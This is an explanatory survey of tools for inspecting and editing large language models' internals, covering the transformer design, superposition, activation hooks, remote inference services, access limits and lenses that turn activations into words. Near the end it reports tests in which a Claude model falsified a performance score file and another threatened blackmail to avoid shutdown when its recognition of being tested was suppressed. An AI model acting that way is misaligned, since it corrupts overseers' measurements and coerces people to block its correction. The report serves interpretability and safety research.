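# Tools for inspecting and editing the internals of large generative models

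## What is inside a generative model that a tool can show or change?

A large generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material by passing an input through billions, and lately trillions, of stored numbers. Developers design a training process that adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good, rather than choosing them by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes on the front page of its interpretability research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

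Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside generative models, and they have built tools that display or change parts of a model's computation. Which parts these tools can reach depends on the model's design, and nearly all current language models share one basic design, the transformer.

### One prompt through a transformer

Cho, Kim and colleagues built *Transformer Explainer* (2024), a web page that runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in the visitor's browser. One of its examples is the unfinished sentence "Data visualization empowers". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers"). The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table learned during training. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2. The model adds a second vector to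 each one to mark the token's position in the text.

From here on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. The 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer the stream at "powers" holds little beyond the identity of that token. By the last layer it holds the model's prediction of what comes next. Each layer in between adds to the vector twice:

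x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices (grids of weights that turn one vector into another). At "powers", a head uses one matrix to turn the vector there into a "query" and another to turn the vectors at "powers" and at every earlier position into "keys". It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and sums the products to score how well they match. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then computes a "value" vector for each position, adds up the values, weighted by those shares, and adds the result to the stream at "powers". A head with a large share on "em", for instance, could bring over information that helps the model treat the two fragments as one word.

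The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each position separately. Its first matrix compares the residual stream with thousands of stored patterns, one per neuron, and a non-linear function turns each match into that neuron's activation. The second matrix holds one fixed output vector per neuron, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, compare this to a memory lookup, in which the stored pattern is the key and the output vector is the content.

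After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "powers" by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token (perhaps "users"), appends it to the text and starts again.

Because of these additions, Ferrando and colleagues show that, apart from a rescaling at the end, the score for "users" is the sum of contributions from the starting vector, each head and each MLP layer. A tool can therefore calculate how much each part contributed directly.

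Current models follow this outline at a very different scale. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models of 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights, with 114.7 billion in the MLP layers and less than one billion in attention (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The MLP share is so large because the model holds many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The model card of *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. Kimi K3 routes each token to 16 of 896 experts, so each step uses about 104 billion weights.

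Some recent designs have also altered the residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel streams at each position, and GLM-5.3-Flash has four, according to *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026). In DeepSeek's version, each layer collapses the streams into one ordinary vector, computes on that, and spreads the result back over the streams. A tool therefore still has a single vector to work with inside a layer, but several between layers. Kimi K3 departs from the running sum by having its layers retrieve earlier results selectively (Kimi, 2026). Its deepest layers have at most nine sources available, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). Peng, Rai and colleagues warn in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. The standard picture still fits most of the published work,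 but it already simplifies some of the largest open models.

### Weights and activations

The walk-through involved two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every prompt. In the walk-through, these were the table of token vectors, the attention matrices, the neurons' patterns and output vectors, and the unembedding. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each prompt, such as the residual stream at "powers" after layer six, the attention shares, or the firing of a neuron.

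Anyone with the right access can print out either kind, but the printout is nearly useless, partly because it is so long. Kimi K3's vectors have 7,168 entries each, so one vector per layer comes to about 667,000 numbers for a single token and over 300 million for a 500-token page.

The individual entries of the residual stream need not stand for anything, so even a short printout of them would not help much. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument for word vectors in *Toy Models of Superposition* and extend it to the residual stream. If we apply a reversible linear transformation to the vectors and build its inverse into the weights that read them, the model behaves identically, but the entries are totally different. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single entry, or a single weight that multiplies it, to stand for anything.

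This argument doesn't apply to neurons in the MLP layers. The model passes each neuron's value through the non-linear function separately, so scrambling the neurons before that step would change the output. This gives researchers a reason to look for meaning in single neurons, though they may not find it. Sharkey and colleagues cite research finding that attention shares are often misleading, even though they look readable because they are percentages attached to words.

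### Features and superposition

Where single entries mean nothing, combinations of entries may. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". It looks as if a fixed direction in the space of vectors, one that may draw a little on every entry, corresponds to gender. Researchers call such a direction a feature. If features are directions, an activation is a weighted sum,

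activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for properties of the input that humans can interpret. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to require that humans can interpret them, because a protein-folding model may well represent some chemical structure that nobody has a concept for yet. They lean towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admit this is slightly circular.

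A two-dimensional space can hold three concepts, even though it has room for only two directions at right angles. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a page 120 degrees apart, can stand for "French", "cooking" and "anger". To read a concept off a point on the page, we measure how far the point lies along that concept's arrow and treat negative results as zero. The drawback is that when two concepts are present at full strength, each reads as only half.

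| Concepts present | Position on the page | Raw readings (French, cooking, anger) | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme is useful only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in most text.

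This is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. Elhage and colleagues produced it in tiny networks that had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that the represented features can all be at right angles as long as they don't outnumber the dimensions, and that beyond this point they have to overlap. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so large spaces can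 fit far more features with little overlap.

Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, but its vectors have only 7,168 entries, so if every token has its own direction in the residual stream, those directions must overlap. An activation can then be split into them in more than one way, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes for its own word directions. Sparse autoencoders and lenses are the most common tools for turning activations into concepts or words, and each gives only one of many possible readings.

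Researchers disagree about whether superposition also affects neurons. For years they used it to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples, some of which were Cammarata's own. The essay estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are treated separately.

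Part of the disagreement comes from whether one looks at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the stream in both cases. They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

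Readable neurons help only if few of them matter at a time, and the evidence on this is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in error across 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest needed 286,000, which is too many for a person to read even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

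Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which seems to fit most of this. The case for the stream is stronger, since a simple count shows that it has too few dimensions. Tigges and colleagues themselves report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Reading, intervening and editing

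Tools do three things with these objects. Reading means copying out activations or weights to display or analyse them, without changing how the model runs. Intervening means changing an activation during a run, for example by setting a neuron to zero or adding a feature's direction to the stream at "powers". The remaining layers then compute from the changed activation, and the effect ends with the run. Editing means changing the weights, which has a lasting effect. For example, rewriting the output vector of the "John" neuron changes what that neuron adds for every later prompt.

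Reading a model's activations establishes only correlation. Suppose a direction in a middle layer is strong whenever the prompt is in French. Later layers may use it to choose French words, or it may be a by-product that they don't use, and the readings would be the same either way. Sharkey and colleagues list this as an open problem for probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by removing the direction and checking whether the model still answers in French.

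Peng and colleagues borrow their version of the test from genetics, where biologists disable a gene, see which function fails, and then restore the gene to see whether the function returns. They trained a model with 781 million weights and four parallel residual streams. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero, measured how far the model's next-token probabilities shifted, then restored one of the two and measured again. Although streams 1 and 3 held rather similar representations, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the shift on average, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%.

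The experiment also shows how an intervention can mislead. Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other. After the experimenters removed both, restoring stream 0 alone undid about 81% of the damage, and restoring stream 2 alone undid about 75%. If they had removed only one, the model might have barely changed, and they could have wrongly concluded that the stream did nothing. This is why tests of complete explanations need more elaborate interventions.

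### How the tools developed

The first tools of this kind were for image classifiers. In the 2010s researchers made pictures of what single neurons responded to. Sharkey and colleagues say these researchers were influenced by the neuroscientific doctrine that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. They found neurons that detected curves or dog snouts, and one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls two projects from 2023. In Anthropic's, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in OpenAI's, about 1.7% of neurons passed the most generous measure. Much of the field turned to features learned by sparse autoencoders, and then to diagrams of how features influence one another. Teams from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind pooled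 their replications of this work on Neuronpedia, a public website, where Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compared the study of models to biology. Interest in neurons revived during 2026, and new lenses appeared. That October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved lens in *Circuits Updates*, with code and a demonstration on Neuronpedia that anyone can try in a browser.

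## What does it take to reach the internals of a large model?

Anyone can try the lens on Neuronpedia in a browser because Neuronpedia has the model's weights, computers powerful enough to run the model, and software that copies activations out of the run. Researchers who want to study a different model, or run an experiment the website doesn't offer, have to find all three themselves. Good software is now free, and researchers can borrow some computing power. The weights are the hardest to get, since the developers of the most capable models don't share them.

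### How a hook works

Most open-weight models run on PyTorch, a programming library that treats a model as a set of nested modules. Each layer is a module, and so is each matrix inside it. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module, and PyTorch calls it just before or after that module runs. The hook can save a copy of the numbers passing through the module or overwrite them.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a small example that uses the model Llama-3.1-8B and the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". The experiment forces three neurons in layer 16 to a high value:

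1. The researcher picks the module that holds the second matrix of the MLP in layer 16. The input to this module is the list of neuron activations.
2. The researcher writes a function that sets entries 394, 5490 and 8929 of that list to 10 at the last token, and attaches it as a hook that runs before the module.
3. The researcher runs the prompt. The earlier layers compute as usual. When the run reaches the chosen module, PyTorch calls the function, which overwrites the three numbers, and the matrix then multiplies the altered list.
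4. The later layers compute from the result, and the model's next word is "lie".
5. The researcher removes the hook, which would otherwise alter every later prompt as well.

To read the neurons instead, the function in step 2 would save a copy of the list and leave the original unchanged. A researcher can also combine reading and editing by copying an activation from one run and pasting it into another to see which parts of the first run's answer appear in the second.

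### Libraries that manage the hooks

Hooks become tedious in larger experiments because the researcher has to write one for each place of interest, and module names and formats differ between model families. Several libraries handle this work.

TransformerLens provides its own versions of models with built-in access points. NNsight wraps a model's existing code without changing it. Its developers at Northeastern University also run the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that hosts large models for researchers. With NNsight, a researcher opens a block of code and writes ordinary Python that refers to any activation as if the model had already computed it. One part of the "lie" experiment takes six lines with a hook and three with NNsight.

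Two newer tools build on vLLM, a program for running a model for many users at once. vLLM is much faster than the standard Hugging Face Transformers library, partly because it merges text from many requests into one batch. A tool that reads or changes activations therefore has to track which rows of the batch belong to which request. vLLM-Lens does this for the residual stream. Neuronpedia's tool, interp-engine, reaches 34 kinds of access point and gives them the same names in every model, including models with several residual streams (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*).

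| Tool | How it reaches activations | Reported speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Its own versions of models, with built-in access points | About 45 times slower than vLLM-Lens | Researchers must host the model themselves |
| NNsight | A wrapper around any PyTorch model | About 11 times slower than vLLM-Lens in version 0.6.3, running on vLLM | Researchers must access layers in the order in which they run |
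| vLLM-Lens | A plugin for vLLM | 8 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers | Covers only the residual stream unless the user extends it |
| interp-engine | Additions to vLLM | Over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Offers a fixed list of access points |

These speeds come from the tools' own developers. The vLLM-Lens team timed 1,000 completions from a model with 30 billion weights on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, while copying the residual stream at one layer. They acknowledge that the results may favour their tool because they had tuned it on the same computing cluster. A test version of NNsight has since matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU, though it was 1.9 times slower on four. Lin's figure of 40 is relative to Hugging Face Transformers, not vLLM-Lens, and the advantage was about sevenfold in Lin's demonstration of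 the Jacobian lens. The ranking may change, but tools built on vLLM make experiments on large models much quicker. For example, the vLLM-Lens team ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights, in under five minutes.

A fast engine is useful only if its activations are correct, and incorrect activations are hard to tell from correct ones. Lin compared interp-engine's output with that of other engines on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other engines, which their developers then fixed with Neuronpedia's help.

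### Holding the model in memory

A researcher also needs hardware to run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible, and uses Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 GB at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100 GPU holds 80 GB, so the weights need 11 GPUs, and the longest prompts require a twelfth. At about $25,000 each, the 12 GPUs cost around $300,000, before servers and electricity. Storing the weights at one byte each reduces this to eight GPUs and $200,000.

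Kimi K3 has almost seven times as many weights. Since each token may need different experts, all the weights have to be in memory. At one byte per weight, they would fill 20 of Nvidia's larger H200 GPUs, which would cost about $640,000 at the prices Solaiman and colleagues give.

Most research has used much smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and recorded the score of each paper's largest open-weight model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although far better open-weight models were available for much of that time. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure were part of the reason. Some researchers surely also chose small models because they are sensible for developing a method. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure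 at Frontier Scale* notes that Anthropic deliberately used a one-layer model with 512 neurons for its 2023 work on sparse autoencoders.

Small models are less useful when they lack the ability a researcher wants to explain. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers. One described testing whether models could use x correctly after being told that it stands for a certain word. GPT-4 had little trouble, but the large open models of the time struggled. The researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could hardly do the task.

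### Borrowing a model: NDIF and eDIF

To reduce the cost, NDIF loads a large model once and lets many researchers experiment on it. They need a way to send an experiment to a remote computer without sending a whole modified model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a method called the intervention graph.

A model's run can be drawn as a graph in which values flow into operations and operations produce new values. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph, connected to the first by "getters", which take values out of the model's run, and "setters", which put values back in. In the "lie" experiment, a getter fetches the neuron activations in layer 16, an operation sets three of them to 10, and a setter returns the altered activations to the model. Another getter fetches the final scores, which the researcher has marked to be saved. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher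 can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

Since the experiment is separate from the model, NNsight can store it as a file or send it elsewhere. When the researcher adds "remote=True", NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model running. NDIF inserts the getters and setters, runs the prompt and returns only the saved values. Several people can use the same copy of the model without affecting one another's results.

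The library has changed since the paper. NDIF's *nnsight*, the documentation for version 0.6.2, describes the user's code as running alongside the model and pausing at each activation until a hook delivers it. One example runs two prompts together, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a row of underscores, and copies the token vectors of the first into the second, so that the model processes the words about the Eiffel Tower in place of the underscores. According to NDIF, the same code can still run either on a laptop or, with the "remote=True" setting, on NDIF in version 0.8.4, from November 2026.

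On an ordinary research cluster, each user has to load the model before starting, and the wait grows almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF's users skip this step. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a network of volunteers' computers that each hold a few layers of a model. The two produced text at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at interventions because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back, whereas NDIF changes them where the model is running.

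NDIF gives researchers free access keys. It can load models on demand, including Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

Europe has had a smaller trial of the same idea. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European Deep Inference Fabric set up at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, with eight GPUs of 48 GB each. From May to June 2025, 16 researchers from seven countries used it on models of up to 70 billion weights. They rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and towards the end they sent over 700 requests on the busiest day. But models sometimes froze, and those spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed. The software couldn't place two models on one GPU, so some memory went unused. Users also waited a long time to download activations, which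 seriously limits any method that needs many of them.

### What it costs to collect activations

A sparse autoencoder needs a very large number of activations to learn its list of features, and a larger model generally requires more. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. For a first attempt, the company collected the residual stream at a single layer for 3 billion tokens of text, about half the length of English Wikipedia. These activations took up about 33 TB after compression.

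The record of one layer takes up 11,000 bytes per token. Ordinary English text takes roughly four, so the record is nearly 3,000 times the size of the text. If each of Kimi K3's 93 layers produced a record this large, the total would be about 3,000 TB.

Time is the other obstacle. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire takes as the speed of a simple set-up, processing 3 billion tokens would take about 347 days. Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, so it would finish in about two and a half days. Ten such machines finished in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have needed closer to a week on the same ten machines.

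Much of the difference arises because Goodfire prepared the text in advance instead of having the model generate it during the collection. A model generates tokens one at a time, since each depends on the ones before it, but it can process all the tokens of an existing text together, which keeps the GPUs busy.

The remaining work was mostly keeping track of data. Goodfire used SGLang, a fast inference program similar to vLLM, which joins unrelated documents into one long row of tokens, cuts long documents into chunks, and splits the model's calculations across eight GPUs. A simple hook would therefore have saved jumbled, partial results. Goodfire instead copied the residual stream just after the MLP's output was added, where SGLang had already combined the partial results from the eight GPUs. The copy first went to a reserved area of GPU memory so that the model could continue without waiting.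 Separate processes then moved it to ordinary memory, sorted the rows back into documents, labelled each row with its token, and wrote them to disk.

A service like NDIF suits experiments that need only a few saved numbers. It is much less suited to collecting 33 TB, which would take about three days to download even at a sustained one gigabit per second. Training large dictionaries of features will therefore probably remain a job for organisations with their own GPUs, and other researchers depend on those organisations to publish the results.

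### Who has permission to look?

Besides software and GPUs, a researcher needs the model's weights, or at least the cooperation of someone who has them. Bucknall and Trager divide access to a model into five categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying, and "meta", which covers information and materials about the model.

| Category | What it covers | Open-weight model | Closed model, for an ordinary customer |
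|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sending prompts, seeing the probabilities of output tokens, choosing how the program picks a token | Everything | Prompts, with the rest depending on the developer |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further | Everything, given enough computing power | Only what the developer offers |
| Inspecting | Viewing weights, activations and gradients (how a small change to each weight would affect the result) | Everything | Nothing |
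| Modifying | Changing weights or activations | Everything | Nothing |
| Meta | Training data, snapshots from training, related models, technical details | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes |

Most customers reach a closed model through an API, a connection that lets their programs send it prompts. Solaiman and colleagues note that some APIs also offer token probabilities or fine-tuning. The APIs of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to activations and gradients, and Heithoff and colleagues write that this makes research on internal mechanisms practically infeasible. The companies' own staff can have access to everything. Outside evaluators of a closed model start with the same access as customers, and the developer decides whether to give them more unless a law requires it.

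In 2023, Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 used models that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine used open models, and two used a mixture. None relied on an API alone. Of the 15 papers on evaluating models, five relied on an API alone, since most evaluators at the time studied only how models responded to given prompts. The interviewees thought sampling was enough for many evaluations but that future models would require a closer look. Seven of the 12 said access had decided which projects they took on.

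Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer "research APIs" to trusted outsiders. Their core list includes token probabilities, fine-tuning, model versions that stay available, families of related models, and better information about models. It leaves out activations, even though they expected access to internals to become essential if interpretability matured. They reasoned that a developer should grant only the access a project needs, to limit misuse and the leaking of weights.

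A developer could let outsiders experiment on a model's internals without giving them the weights. Bucknall and Trager observe that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations it reads, or switch off part of a model without knowing the original values. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present the intervention graph as a technical standard for this kind of access. The developer would keep the model on its own computers, run the outsider's experiment and return the results. It would still have to control which values people could save, because NNsight can return weights as easily as activations. The technical side seems largely solved, but companies must still be willing to provide this access, which matters a good deal for competition and oversight.

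### What the laboratories have released

The companies that keep their best models closed have still published many interpretability tools. Neuronpedia hosts most of the well-known ones:

- Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Gemma Scope 2 contains sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few features at a time.
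- Anthropic released natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into sentences, the Jacobian lens, and HeadVis, a browser for attention heads. Researchers in its Fellows programme contributed Circuit Tracer, which draws attribution graphs.
- Alibaba released Qwen Scope for its own Qwen models.
- OpenAI released sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and a small experimental model with unusually few connections, which makes its computation easier to trace.
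- Goodfire released a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released several for Llama models.

Independent researchers have filled some of the gaps. For example, David Chanin published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. In November 2026 Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

Neuronpedia lists more than 40 models, all open-weight, and none is a Claude or Gemini model. Many of the tools work only on the model they were made for. The same direction can stand for different things in two models, so a sparse autoencoder or an NLA trained on Gemma can't be used to interpret Claude's activations. Anthropic has published methods that outsiders can apply to open models but not to Claude, because it keeps Claude's weights and activations private. Outsiders therefore have to rely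 on Anthropic's reports of what the tools find in Claude.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Findings about open-weight models are more likely to apply to closed models if the open-weight models are nearly as capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December 2026 with an index that combines benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

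How far open models lag depends on the date and the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, which would make estimates based on those tests too low. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released.

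The practical lag for interpretability is longer than three months because someone has to adapt the software to each new model, find the GPUs to run it, and train new sparse autoencoders or NLAs. Neuronpedia does not list Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo, or even Kimi K3 from July. Most of the models it lists have fewer than 35 billion weights.

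## How are activations turned into readable words and concepts?

An activation copied out of a model is just a list of several thousand numbers. A lens turns the list into words by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary against it and showing the best matches. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the activation into features from a large learned set, and someone then has to work out what each feature stands for. Both methods look for directions that span many entries in the list. In late 2026 several researchers argued that this is often unnecessary in the MLP layers, because single neurons there are already readable.

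### The logit lens

The simplest lens, the logit lens, reuses the model's own last step. It rescales the stream h at an earlier layer, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U and applies softmax, as if the layers in between did not exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Applying the unembedding directly to activations works well in layers near the output, because most of the information in the residual stream at that point remains there through the final layer. In earlier layers, a concept may be represented along a different direction, which later layers convert into the one the unembedding uses.

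A toy model has two numbers in its stream and two words in its vocabulary, "cat" and "dog", with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). At a middle layer the stream is h = (1, 0), and the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. If we leave out the rescaling, the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0, so the reading is "cat". But the final stream will be (0, 1), which gives "dog" the higher score. A better lens would first multiply h by J, the matrix that swaps the coordinates. Then Jh = (0, 1), and the reading is "dog".

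### The Jacobian lens

The later layers of a real model do something far more complicated than a swap, and what they do depends on the prompt. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic approximated their effect with a single matrix per layer, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The matrix is an average of Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, and each slope gives how much one number in the final stream would change if one number in the earlier stream changed slightly. The team computed these tables on a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. They averaged over the positions t where a change could start and the positions t′, from t onwards, where it could have an effect:

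J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J leaves every vector as it is, this is the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates what a model could output from what it is about to output. For example, a push along a direction that stands for France would make "Paris" more likely in a prompt that asks for a capital, and "euro" more likely in a prompt about money. A Jacobian from either prompt alone would tie the direction to that prompt's answer. Over a thousand varied prompts, these particular effects should mostly average out, leaving a general tendency to make the model output "France" at some point. Effects on later positions matter too, since a model may represent a concept for many tokens before it outputs the word.

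An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but it trains the map to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that its readings tend to show the answer early and omit the intermediate steps. They preferred even the plain logit lens to the tuned lens, because the logit lens picked up much of the same content as the Jacobian lens, though less reliably in earlier layers.

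### What the lens found in Claude

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers, the readings are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they are concepts related to the task, and in the last few layers they are the next token.

Readings from the middle layers often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they include "spider". The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top reading across a range of layers. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results and the answer appeared in the order they are calculated. The number 21 became the top reading about 71% of the way through the model, 42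 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Some readings can help explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held it. "Manipulation" appeared in the readings as the model typed the false values. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the readings included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail, which it never did with them in place. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

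### Testing a reading with a swap

A concept such as "spider" could appear in a reading of the activations without influencing the answer. Gurnee and colleagues test for this by replacing one concept with another and checking whether the answer changes to match.

Each token has a lens vector, the direction in the stream at a given layer that disposes the model to say it. In the two-word example, the lens vector for "dog" at the middle layer is (1, 0) and the one for "cat" is (0, 1). The activation h = (1, 0) therefore has a "dog" coordinate of 1 and a "cat" coordinate of 0. Exchanging the coordinates gives (0, 1), which the later layers turn into "cat". In general, with the two lens vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the two coordinates in a list c, and σ(c) for the same list in reverse order, the new activation is

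h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Everything at right angles to the two lens vectors stays as it was.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" in this way changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping that step for a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the "spider" vector doesn't simply contain a bit of "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

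Gurnee and colleagues also tried the same swap in different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and the failures clustered where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. A strong reading seems to be good evidence that the model can use the concept, while a weak one is much less reliable.

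Even a strong reading doesn't establish that the model is using the concept for its current task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often regardless of the task. Replacing the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside the model made it name French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

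The readings can also leave out information the model has, so a word's absence is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed line lengths, it breaks lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters it has used, yet no numbers appear in the readings. Numbers do appear when someone asks for the count, and swapping one for another in the activations then changes the answer from 46 to 65.

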